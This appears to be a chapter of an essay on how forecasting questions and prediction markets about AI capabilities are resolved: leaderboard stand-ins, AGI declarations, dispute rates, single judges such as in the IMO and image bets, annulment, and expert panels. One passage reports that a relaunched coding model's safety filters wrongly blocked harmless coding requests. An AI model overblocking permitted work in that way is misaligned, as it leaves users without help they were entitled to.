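Two markets on which company has the best AI model could correctly resolve to different companies on the same day if their scoring rules differ. Some use scores with *style control*, a statistical adjustment meant to remove the advantage that long, neatly formatted answers tend to have with voters. The August 2025 market used scores without it. A January 2026 market used scores with it and resolved to Google, according to Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?*. The market for the end of 2026 uses scores without it, according to Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*.

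Polymarket has also switched from comparing models by score to comparing them by rank. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* gives the score-based rules, and Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* gives the rank-based ones. Under the older rules, a tie on score went to whichever name came first in the alphabet, so Google would beat xAI. Under the newer rules, a tie on rank goes to the model with the higher unrounded score, and alphabetical order decides only if the models are still tied. Alphabetical order has nothing to do with quality, but it is predictable and doesn't require a committee.

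The resolver checks the leaderboard at noon Eastern time, so a model that takes the lead an hour later doesn't count. If the site is down, the market stays open until it returns. If it never returns, the outcome depends on the market's rules. The company market for the end of 2026 would use another source. Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* would resolve to "Other". According to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, a market on whether any model will reach a given score would resolve to no.

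Following the rules exactly can produce a question that few people would have thought to ask. In the market for 31 August 2026, traders gave claude-opus-5-high a 53% chance and claude-opus-5-max, the same Anthropic model at a different setting, 45%. Traders had little doubt about which company was ahead, so they were mostly betting on whether voters preferred the model with more effort or less.

News reports can omit these qualifications. On 13 October 2026, Polymarket's odds of having the best model at the end of the month were 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and less than 1% for OpenAI. 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, presented the odds as the market's judgment of each company's technical strength. They are forecasts of which company will rank first in one table. A company with a 1% chance of ranking first could be a close second, or have a much stronger model that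 it hasn't released.

Developers could move up this table without building a more capable model. They could tune a model to voters' tastes, which raises its score most when style control is off. They could also enter several versions and promote only the one that scores highest. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and random error in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten will on average score about 7.7 points above their shared true level by luck alone. Further votes would shrink this lead, but a market that resolves soon after the launch could still use the inflated score.

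Arena may also have a conflict of interest. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. If the companies it ranks are among the customers, Arena has an interest in keeping them happy. That isn't evidence of biased rankings, but it would give Arena a stake in the results traders bet on, which a weather station doesn't have.

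### An official announcement

An author can also ask whether somebody will say that the event has happened, which avoids measuring anything. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) asked whether a government would declare by 31 July 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been achieved in its own country. It lists several conflicting definitions of AGI without choosing one. A declaration would count even if experts rejected it.

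The rules require a statement from an official source, such as a head of government, a minister or an agency, acting in an official capacity. The statement must contain "Artificial General Intelligence" or "AGI" and make a formal announcement or a major claim of achievement. An American official who said "OpenAI has achieved AGI" would qualify. A French official who said that the United States had achieved it would not, nor would anyone who said "this is practically AGI" or announced "superintelligence" instead.

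Resolving a question on an announcement means the resolver has to interpret a statement rather than decide whether a machine is AGI. This can still require judgment. If a president said "we have AGI now" halfway through an answer about tariffs, the resolver would have to decide whether the remark was a major claim or an off-hand one. But most people could settle that from a transcript in a few minutes, which they couldn't do with a dispute over what AGI is.

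The trouble is that the forecast may say little about AGI. Write *A* for the chance that AGI arrives by the deadline, *s* for the chance of a declaration if it does, and *f* for the chance of one if it doesn't. The chance of a yes is then

P(yes) = *A* × *s* + (1 − *A*) × *f*

Suppose that *A* is 10%, *s* is 20% because governments like secrecy, and *f* is 2% because officials sometimes boast. The right forecast is 2% plus 1.8%, or 3.8%, and nearly half of that comes from false declarations. These numbers are invented, but any plausible set has the same problem, because a government can keep a real achievement quiet and can very easily announce an imaginary one. The question therefore suits people who want to forecast government rhetoric rather than when AGI will arrive.

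### Wording and disputes on Polymarket

Clear rules and a good source should at least reduce the number of disputes over rulings. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) tested this in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, using 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets listed between January 2023 and May 2026. Data on challenges to proposed outcomes was available for 529,408 of these markets. Only 1,634 of them (0.31%) had at least one challenge, but those markets accounted for 8.6% of the group's trading volume.

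Raw dispute rates varied widely with the named source. Only 0.08% of markets that used a blockchain price feed led to a dispute, as did 0.15% of those that relied on a sports authority. The rate was 1.01% where the text had no identifiable source and 1.64% where the outcome depended on whether a public figure or outlet mentioned a particular word. Markets that relied on entertainment sources, such as box-office trackers, had the highest rate, 3.79%, but that is based on just 18 disputes in 475 markets.

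Raw dispute rates reflect both a market's wording and its subject. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, so rules five grades harder to read would have about 2.8 times the odds. In a separate model that adjusted for topic and quarter, the odds of a dispute were 4.93 times as high for contracts in which the software could identify no source as for contracts with a mechanical feed.

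Contracts with at least one clause about an edge case, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among those contracts, however, the ones that covered more contingencies had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro think contract writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, the contracts with clauses were already riskier, and covering more contingencies may help.

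These are all associations, because authors choose a contract's subject, source and wording together, and nobody assigned hard-to-read wording at random. A contract about a peace deal needs more complicated rules than one about the price of Bitcoin, and would probably cause more disputes even if it were well written. Matching by topic removes only part of this problem, since the study sorts everything on Polymarket into just 40 topics.

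Mahrous and Di Pietro nearly made this mistake when they studied trading volume. Vague language seemed to raise a market's volume far above that of other markets on the same event. They then found that the vague phrases were standard text that appeared almost only in the main market of each event, which draws the most trading anyway. Once they compared markets with the same structure, most of the effect disappeared and the rest could have been chance. An experiment that gave similar contracts different wording would be far more convincing.

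The results also require caution when applied to AI capabilities. Of the markets, 343,098, more than two-fifths, are bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall in a 15-minute window. A dispute shows only that someone challenged a proposed ruling, and a misaligned contract can resolve unchallenged because everyone agrees what its text requires.

Even precise contracts about the same event may be different bets. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of contracts on the highest temperature in New York. Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often record different temperatures. A trader who buys yes on one site and no on the other could therefore lose both bets.

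Gebele and Matthes matched more than 100,000 events across ten venues and found that about 6% were listed on more than one venue at the same time. Even for contracts they judged equivalent, prices differed by 2–4% on average. They attribute this gap to obstacles to trading across venues rather than disagreement about the events, so it doesn't measure the effect of wording. Still, the price on one site can't be used as the price of an equivalent contract on another.

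### Tracking, ageing and gaming

Whether a stand-in tracks an ability depends on which ability the asker had in mind. Kalshi's contract on the best coding model at the end of 2026 resolves by LiveBench's coding average, which is made up of tasks in writing and completing code. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in late August that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, while Google's highest model was sixteenth with 78.89. Less than seven weeks later, Polymarket's traders thought Google was the most likely company to lead Arena. Expected new models may explain part of the difference, but writing working code is also a different ability from producing answers that voters prefer. The gap between the top scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is a more extreme case of two stand-ins giving different results.

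Even with the right benchmark, the score can depend on more than the underlying model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June and relaunched it in July with new safety filters, which wrongly caught some harmless coding requests. Some experts believed that the score of 85.99 included the effect of those filters. Such a score suits a question about the product people can buy, but is flawed for one about what the underlying model can do.

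The LiveBench contract also shows the benefit of a good stand-in, because no forecaster had to guess what Kalshi meant by "best". Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight gave it a median chance of 35.0%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%. The panel was mainly uncertain about which models the companies would release before the deadline, which is the kind of thing forecasters should disagree about.

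Stand-ins are most likely to stay useful over short periods. The August 2026 Arena market was open for 17 days, so its author could assume that the leaderboard would still exist at the end and that most of the contenders were already known. LiveBench periodically rewrites its questions to stop models from memorising the answers, so a score of 85 in one year may not be comparable to a score of 85 in another. A ranking is more robust to such changes than a fixed threshold, as long as all the leading models are tested on the new questions.

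A list of contenders can go out of date too. Kalshi's coding market had nine contracts, each for a named company, and all nine pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. Abacus.AI, which was unlisted, was already fifth in August, about 3.5 points behind the leader. The panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%, so by its estimate the nine contracts together were worth about 90 cents, rather than the dollar that someone who read only the headline might expect.

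The premise that nobody can game the stand-in is the weakest of the three, and using an official source doesn't guarantee it. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite research that found manipulation of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts but not the fifteen-minute ones. Manipulators could succeed by moving the number briefly, without deceiving the resolver. A leaderboard market that resolves from one table at noon has a similar weakness. Averaging a model's rank over several dates would make a brief push less useful but would complicate the rule. Bundles such as the Metaculus questions are harder to game because a cheat has to beat several unrelated tests at once, but they are also the most likely to include a test that nobody can run any more.

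The translation question's criteria name no stand-in for the vague term, and a resolver who picked one after seeing the study would be picking the answer. If the author had asked whether readers would choose the AI at least as often as an average professional, the resolver could quickly rule yes, by 104 to 96. If the author had also required that the AI make no more serious errors than the professional, the ruling would be no, because the AI made 9 and the professional made 3. A leaderboard based on the votes of readers who know only English would probably favour the AI, since they can't see most of its mistakes. A rule that waited for a publisher to announce an AI translator as good as its human ones would resolve the question as no, because the evidence includes no such announcement.

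## Resolution by one judge

Question writers can fix the meaning of a vague term with a stand-in before anyone forecasts, or they can leave the term vague and have someone decide at the end whether the event happened. In the simplest version of the second approach, one judge decides, and that judge's reading of the question matters as much to forecasters as AI progress does.

### Who rules, and who can overrule

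On Manifold, a question's creator normally rules on it. Manifold's instructions to its moderators let them correct a ruling and warn the creator if everyone agrees that the ruling contradicts the criteria. If there is room for interpretation, the ruling stands even when the case for it is poor, and moderators can only comment.

This gives the creator of a vague question almost complete control over how it resolves, because informed people disagree about borderline cases by definition and so will never all agree that a ruling on one is wrong.

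On Manifold, a market's creator can settle a borderline case alone, but moderators who step in for an absent creator face stricter rules. If the answer is obvious, they may resolve the market once the creator has been inactive on the site for two weeks, and they give an active creator a day to respond first. If the criteria are unclear, they try to reach the creator, for a couple of months if necessary. If they can't, three moderators must agree unanimously on a reading, or the market closes as N/A, Manifold's label for annulment.

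Metaculus tells question authors not to reserve the ruling for themselves or give it to anyone else in the community. Authors can resolve only their own private questions, which don't count towards public scores. Metaculus makes an exception for questions it considers potentially among the most important 1% on the site, which it can assign to a "Resolution Council" of one or more people. It may replace a member who is unavailable. Metaculus also corrects rulings that were wrong given the information available at the time. It requires stronger evidence from people who complain about unclear criteria only after a question closes.

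The parties to a private bet can choose anyone as the judge. They often judge the result themselves and name a third person to decide if they disagree. The two men who bet on cultured meat had to find an arbiter after their dispute had begun.

### What one judge does well and badly

A single judge costs little and can rule within minutes. Manifold lets anyone ask about almost anything partly because it doesn't need staff to check each question's wording first. A judge can also weigh things that are hard to put in a rule and follow a question's purpose when its wording fails.

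A single judge can be more predictable than a committee, at least to people who know the judge's past rulings. Forecasters can also ask in advance how the judge would treat a hypothetical result. On a market, however, the answer is public, so a trader who has noticed an ambiguity may lose their advantage by asking about it. Some traders therefore bet before asking.

Leaving the decision to one person also causes this method's weaknesses. The share of borderline cases that resolve yes, *q* in the earlier formula, depends on that person's opinions. For example, the creator of a Manifold market on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022 planned to resolve a doubtful case to a percentage. A trader with a lot of money at stake would have wanted to research the creator's sympathies as well as the war. The judge may also lose interest, disappear, or hold a large position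 in the market.

### The bet on AI images

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to draw scenes exactly as described. Image models of the time could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but were likely to put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. The terms listed five scenes and allowed ten images of each. Alexander would win if the best model on 1 June 2025 got at least three scenes right "in every particular". He could choose the model. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge any disagreement.

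Alexander claimed victory that September, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had correctly drawn a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Imagen didn't generate people, so he had asked for robots instead, a substitution the original terms didn't mention. He excused a doubtful robot farmer because the substitution had made the scene harder. He was stricter with another Google model, PARTI, which got a third scene right only in its eleventh image.

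Readers objected to Alexander's count of three successes, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his staff to check the images. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that they accepted the cat but found no clear bell on the llama's tail and thought the basketball more orange than red. They counted only one success, even though they were judging the same images and the terms were unusually concrete. Alexander had published the images, which made the check possible, and he withdrew the claim.

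Forecasters on Metaculus then predicted whether a model would win the bet in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022). The community forecast stood at 90%. In January 2024, Chen's team credited DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model, with two scenes out of five, and the question resolved no. A 90% forecast therefore received a Brier score of 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible. Traders elsewhere had put the chance at 62%, and some insulted Chen in the comments.

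Chen's team seems to have judged with some care. The prompt for the cat described a man "looking at a cat wearing a top hat", so grammatically either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. Surge AI explained that its raters had chosen the likelier reading, that the cat was wearing it. Forecasters also had fair warning, since Chen's team had rejected two of Alexander's three claimed successes before the Metaculus question opened.

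By December 2024, Google's Imagen 3 had probably met the terms. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four of the five scenes as correct, using only four images per scene. Alexander counted three as correct in an Imagen 3 attempt from the same month, which would still have been enough. He tried to get a ruling from Chen but couldn't reach him, so he let the bet run to its end date.

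On 1 June 2025, images from ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The judge had to decide whether the ball counted as red even though the prompt was very detailed and the winner was clear.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the bet's specific terms, but not that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts. His complaint in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* was that the terms didn't match that ability, so no judge of the five scenes could have satisfied him. Alexander reported that the model still failed on a more complicated scene. If the bet had asked whether AI had mastered compositionality, Gwern would have had to decide how complicated a scene AI should be able to draw.

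### Wording or purpose

Even administrators who prefer to follow the text have to supply some of its meaning. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. By common sense, the bombs of 1945 don't count, although the question doesn't mention them. Metaculus was less willing to reinterpret a question about whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. Facebook had done so before the question opened, and the author hadn't known, so Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous.

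The contract on North Korea's missile launch illustrates the argument for following a question's purpose, and other precise questions can fail in the same way. A question on whether Congress will pass a particular gun bill would resolve no if Congress put the same measure into another bill. A question about "a bill such as" that one would capture the event better, but it would be less clear which bills count. Adding conditions can make this problem worse, because each one is another way for the criteria to diverge from the headline. Kalshi's contract on student debt forgiveness required a law or an executive order, so traders who expected forgiveness lost money when the government announced it by another route.

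The argument for following a question's wording is that forecasters can't see what its author had in mind. Friends may share an understanding of what a question is for, but thousands of strangers probably won't. In 2022 Manifold had a market on how much of Petrov Day, the anniversary of a nuclear false alarm, would pass before someone used a red button to take down the front page of the discussion site LessWrong. Someone took it down within hours. The site's administrators restored the page because a bug had let an unauthorised user press the button, and the market's creator decided that the incident didn't count. Someone who had bet on the plain wording could see the price move against them after apparently being right. The creator eventually annulled the market.

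One compromise is for the judge to follow clear wording even when it defeats the question's purpose, and to use the purpose only to choose between readings of unclear wording. This seems right, but it doesn't settle disputes about whether the wording is clear. An author can be certain that a sentence has only one meaning while a careful forecaster sees two.

For questions about AI capabilities, the compromise will usually favour purpose, because phrases like "as good as a professional" are unclear. The question writer should therefore state the purpose in the criteria and say whether it overrides the listed tests. Two translation questions with the same headline need different rulings if one is meant to help publishers decide whether to replace their translators and the other is meant to measure progress in machine translation.

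### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. They looked for a prediction on which they differed and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold in it, and put Yudkowsky's estimate at 16% or more.

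Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8), or one bit, which would double the weight of his opinion relative to Christiano's. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit, which would raise his relative weight by about a tenth. Christiano later added that observers could reasonably update less because neither man had thought hard about the question.

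Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, opened a market there on the disagreement, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In April 2025 a trader correctly objected that this rule favoured yes. If each man independently had a 30% chance of accepting a doubtful result, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Manifold also had a version with cash prizes. When someone asked on Manifold why it had closed, the reply was that the criteria weren't good enough for that version.

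The two men had also described slightly different events. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest it entered. Yudkowsky had disliked an existing challenge's rule that the AI must be open-source before the contest began, and had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". When OpenAI's o3 models appeared, one trader thought a gold-level score on the 2024 problems should count if the model had never seen them. Another thought only the 2025 contest could still settle the question. Christiano told them in the comments that he would judge by the 2025 contest and expected Yudkowsky to agree.

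Before that contest, he posted a much longer account of how he would decide:

- The AI had to solve enough problems completely to earn gold, with no partial credit, and had 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
- If a company didn't disclose the running time and its method seemed to benefit from a great deal of computing, he would assume that it had taken too long.
- A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, although one system could generate many proofs and choose among them.
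- He would presume that nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems if the attempt came within a week of the contest, and would become more suspicious after that.
- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If there was serious doubt and no defensible claim to gold, he would resolve to his own probability that the answers deserved it.

Christiano didn't like the idea of counting an attempt made late in 2025, but thought the market would probably resolve yes if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis.

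In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that this was just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the contest's own coordinators graded Google's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's and had to agree on each score. OpenAI said its model had worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours without tools or internet access.

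The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons when competitors choose their own test conditions. A team that submits only the best of several answers, or quietly withdraws when none are good, can look far stronger than it would under exam conditions. Christiano's statement covered how answers were chosen, the running time and the grading. It could not establish whether a company's account was true, but forecasters knew roughly how much he would accept without verification.

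The market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. In the comments on Christiano's original post, one person thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards, and another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording. Manifold lists the market as resolved on 9 December 2025, nearly five months after the announcement. It almost certainly resolved yes, since a no would normally have had to wait until the end of the year.

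A competing market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, relied on written rules instead of the two men. The rules excluded earlier contests, banned internet access and set a deadline one month after the event. A trader still had to ask whether a combination of several language models counted as "an AI", but one comment settled that it did. In the original market, traders also had to guess when either of two busy people would make a statement.

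### Annulment or a probability

A judge who can't decide may annul the question and give everyone their money back. A user called dreev argues in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that this is often unfair. Annulment reverses every trade, so it takes back profits even from people who correctly predicted a price movement and sold long before the dispute. It also makes traders less willing to do research.

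Annulling a market can even be a way to cheat. In dreev's example, someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on yes. If aliens come, the creator wins. If they don't, the creator points out that the question never said "extraterrestrial" and proposes annulling the market, citing fairness.

Suppose aliens have a 1% chance of arriving, and the creator can get the market annulled in 90% of the cases where none arrive. The market then has a 1% chance of resolving yes and a 9.9% chance of resolving no, so a yes share is worth 1 / (1 + 9.9) of a dollar, or about 9 cents. Traders who foresee this will push the price to about nine times the true probability, and those who don't will lose money to the creator.

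Ordinary traders can use a milder version of this by keeping quiet about an ambiguity, betting on the more profitable reading and demanding an annulment if the judge chooses the other one. A judge should therefore be wary of annulment requests from people who are losing. Annulment is fair if the problem was about equally likely to arise whichever way the underlying event turned out. Otherwise, it's reasonable only if the criteria provided for it in advance, as horse-racing betting rules commonly do when the horse doesn't run, or if somebody changed the criteria after people had bet.

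Even an annulment made in good faith discards forecasters' work. In *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), Metaculus asked whether people would be able to do so through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. About 1,300 forecasters gave it a 75% chance. The site lists the question as opened on 10 January 2025 and annulled on 30 January. Metaculus defines an annulment as meaning that the facts were clear but the question didn't provide for them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, whose favorite 2025 question this had been, took it as proof that the hardest part is asking the right question.

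Manifold also allows a judge to resolve a market to a probability. If the judge chooses 40%, a yes share pays 40 cents and a no share pays 60. This gives a yes share the same expected value as drawing lots with a 40% chance of yes, but nobody loses everything on the draw. Traders can still profit from their research. Metaculus doesn't offer this option for yes-or-no questions, so its administrators have to choose yes or no, or leave the forecasts unscored.

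However, the percentage can mean two things. Christiano's percentage would have been his confidence in a fairly definite event, that a jury would award full marks. In dreev's essay, 75% can also mean that the event partly happened. The translation question needs the second meaning, because everybody already knows the figures and more evidence would not tell the judge how much serious errors should matter, so two judges could agree on everything about the study and still choose 30% and 60%.

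Percentage rulings also make bias harder to detect. A judge who moves a ruling from 40% to 55% changes the payout by 15 cents a share, and hardly anyone could prove that 55% was wrong.

### Judges who trade on their own rulings

Jacob Pfau dealt with that risk by not betting in his own market. His Manifold market, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, was on whether an AI system would beat Metaculus's combined human forecast. If nobody showed that one had, and no negative result appeared in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to Pfau's credence that one engineer could adapt a pre-2026 AI to do it with four months of work. He would measure success by the average Brier score over all yes-or-no questions on Metaculus.

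Relying on Pfau's judgment directly addresses the problem of counterfactual questions, but it also makes the price partly a forecast of his opinion. His promise not to trade was therefore important. He kept it when a relevant paper appeared, though he joked that he regretted it. He also proposed clarifications in the comments and gave traders a week to object before adopting one. However, a judge can see the market price and may reasonably learn from it. If traders are forecasting Pfau's credence and Pfau is partly following the traders, the final number may contain less independent judgment than it seems to.

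An episode in May 2023 showed the danger of letting judges trade in markets they resolve. A new user called Quinesweeper created three markets on whether a well-known statement about AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July, then began buying yes in the May market. He had inside knowledge that the Center for AI Safety was preparing one, in which prominent researchers and company leaders would call for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Other traders couldn't tell whether he knew something or planned to resolve the market as yes regardless of what happened.

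According to Manifold, its team promised to correct a false ruling so that traders could bet on their real beliefs. The Center feared a leak and asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, and he then sold his shares. The statement appeared on 30 May and the market resolved yes.

Manifold's promise worked because anyone could check whether such a statement had appeared. It would help much less on the translation question, where moderators would let either answer stand. A dishonest creator therefore has the most freedom when the question is ambiguous, which is also when traders most need protection. Manifold watches for creators who profit from an ambiguous ruling, but gives them the benefit of the doubt the first time unless the fraud is very obvious. After a repeat offence, moderators annul or correct the market and report the creator for a possible fine or ban.

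A ban on trading by the judge would be simpler and fairer, at least for vague questions. The judge could still have other interests in the outcome, such as a public reputation for optimism about AI or a job at a company whose model is under test. Formal arbitration has disclosure rules for such connections. However, a judge's opinion does not necessarily bias the ruling. Surge AI ruled that DALL-E 3 had fallen short in the same article in which it said it expected Alexander to win his bet by 2025.

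### One judge and the translation question

Under Manifold's rules, the creator of the translation question could rule yes because of the readers' preferences or no because of the serious errors, and moderators would overturn neither ruling. The creator could also choose 40%, with much the same freedom. A Metaculus administrator would probably annul the question, since the facts are clear but the criteria don't specify which of them matter. A literary translator appointed as judge might well rule no because of the errors, but forecasters would have had little reason to expect that.

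Forecasters would have known the standard if the judge had published a reading of the question when it opened. The judge might have specified that the AI would be compared with an average professional, that excerpts were acceptable, that no human could edit the AI's output, and that the AI must do at least as well with readers while making no more than one and a half times as many serious errors. The ruling would then be no, because the AI made three times as many. Forecasters might have disliked the standard, but they could have studied error rates instead of trying to predict how the judge would interpret the question.

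A judge can't anticipate everything, so it also helps to rule in advance on a few hypothetical results, including some close to the line. A judge who says yes to 4 errors against 3 and no to 6 against 3 tells forecasters more than one who promises to be reasonable. In the statement, the judge should also say whose account of a private test they will believe, whether doubtful cases will resolve to a percentage or be annulled, and how long forecasters will have to object to a clarification. The judge should also disclose any connections to the companies involved and promise not to trade.

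Finally, the judge should name a date for the ruling and a substitute. Manifold's *Major AI companies like OpenAI and Anthropic will stop investing in MCP*, a market on a standard for connecting AI models to other software, does both in two sentences. The people who made the original prediction will judge it, and if they haven't published a review by the end of February, the market's creator will judge it instead.

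## Resolution by a panel of experts

A ruling by one person can depend on that person's taste, and it may never come if the person loses interest. A panel reduces both risks, because one eccentric member can't decide a case alone and the others can carry on if somebody leaves. Anyone offering bribes also has to reach several people. A panel can also bring together different expertise, since few people can judge both a Polish novelist's style and the design of a reader study.

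Panels are expensive, though. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a human judge could resolve almost any imprecise forecast, but often at a prohibitive cost. A panel multiplies that cost by the number of members, so it makes sense mainly for important questions on which informed people are likely to disagree.

### What extra judges can correct

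Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of being right, and the judges make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of three judges is right 89.6% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.8³, or 51.2%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%). With five judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. Going from one judge to three therefore cuts the error rate almost in half, as does going from three to five.

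Voting makes a panel less accurate than a single judge if the judges are usually wrong. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right, a panel of three is right 35.2% of the time and a panel of five 31.7%.

The assumption that judges err independently is harder to satisfy. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the wording or the briefing misleads every judge in the same way, and that each judge is still right 80% of the time overall. A panel of three is then right about 84% of the time, and no panel, however large, can exceed 85%. Adding judges does not correct a misreading they all share. For example, more raters would not have fixed the 2018 study of Chinese news translation, because all of them would have scored isolated sentences.

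Judges can protect their independence by each writing down a provisional ruling before they discuss the question. Discussion may correct an obvious mistake, but it also lets one confident judge persuade the rest, so it helps to keep a record of the provisional rulings.

### What "right" means in a borderline case

The arithmetic applies only if there is a right answer. In a borderline case the judges agree on the facts, so they must be right or wrong about something else, possibly how a careful forecaster would have read the question when it opened. The question's stated purpose and early comments are evidence of that reading.

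"Right" could also mean whatever most qualified people would say. The panel is then a small sample from a larger group, and its ruling depends partly on who is drawn. If 60% of the group would say yes, a random panel of five will say yes 68% of the time, so nearly one panel in three will contradict the majority of the group. Even a panel of 25 will do so about 15% of the time. A forecaster who knows the group's opinion can set *q*, the share of borderline cases that resolve yes, at 60% for one randomly drawn judge and 68% for a panel of five. Larger panels are therefore more predictable, even when nobody can say that they are more accurate.

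The panel's split can be used as the resolution, so a 3–2 vote for yes would resolve the question to 60%. That preserves information that a majority ruling discards, but the organiser has to decide how to count the votes. The Clark Center Forum, which polls American and European economists, publishes two versions of its results, according to its *Methodology*. One counts every member equally and includes those who didn't answer in the total. The other leaves out non-respondents and weights each answer by the economist's confidence, from 1 to 10. If three members of a five-person panel said yes with a confidence of 3 and two said no with a confidence of 9, the first method would give 60% and the second 33%.

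Using the split also limits what a dishonest member can gain in close cases, though majority rule limits it more in clear ones. On a panel of five, switching one vote from no to yes always adds 20 cents to the value of a yes share under the split. Under majority rule, it adds a dollar if the other four members are tied and nothing otherwise. If each of those four has a 60% chance of voting yes, they tie about 35% of the time, so the expected gain is about 35 cents. If each has a 95% chance, the expected gain is less than 2 cents.

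Neither method fixes a badly worded question. A contributor to the forum discussion *Research idea: evaluate the IGM economic experts panel* observed that the panel's economists very often complain about phrases such as "would greatly increase" when nobody has defined "greatly". Experts can split 3–2 only because they interpret a word differently.

### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a standing panel that any forecasting project could use. It was meant for the four kinds of question that are hard to turn into a checkable event. The founders wanted at least five members initially, and perhaps twenty or more later, from different organisations and branches of AI. Members had to be at least PhD students and to understand that a question's literal wording can differ from its intent.

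The founders put no limit on membership because they could pick members at random for each verdict. Random selection would spread the work and make lobbying harder, because nobody would know long in advance whom to lobby. Members would meet about once a quarter and vote by majority, without having to give reasons. The founders estimated that each batch of questions would take a member five to nine hours, and they planned to pay a symbolic fee for this work.

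An organisation that wanted a verdict had to fill in a form, *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, with the exact wording to put to the members. According to the form, forecasters should know this wording too, which is a sensible precaution against rephrasing the question just before the vote. The organisers might also do their own research and prepare a briefing. That would save the members time, but a slanted briefing could bias them all in the same direction, and a majority vote can't correct an error they share.

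A public database was supposed to list past verdicts and pending requests. Forecasters could have used it to see how the council treated borderline cases, but a verdict without reasons does little to help predict how the next case will be decided, especially by different people.

The council seems to have stopped operating without any announcement. By about 2023, *Long list of AI questions*, a collection prepared for Open Philanthropy, assigned many of its questions to a "[resolution council]", a placeholder to be filled in later. It said that this would make the questions easier to resolve if someone could find a council willing to make the effort. One question was how much the Chinese government would spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, a figure the government probably won't publish.

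The same list includes a question asking a council how much risk of human extinction would come from a training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, with the caveat that this "defeats the point a bit" because the council might know no more than the forecasters did. Whether a panel would know more than the forecasters is a good test of whether it is worth having. By 2040 a panel might have budgets, leaks and satellite photographs of data centres, which would give it an advantage over someone forecasting in 2023, but on the extinction question it might have only its own forecast.

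### Named members and future surveys

When Metaculus assigns a question to a Resolution Council, the resolution criteria list the members, who must choose the resolution that best fits the question. An administrator might well annul a borderline question, but a council should normally choose the nearest answer. Forecasters are therefore less likely to waste their work, but they have to estimate *q* instead. It helps that they can read what the members have written, though this is less useful on a long-running question because the membership may change before the ruling. The rules also don't specify how a divided council decides, whereas the committees that rule on credit derivatives settle this in advance.

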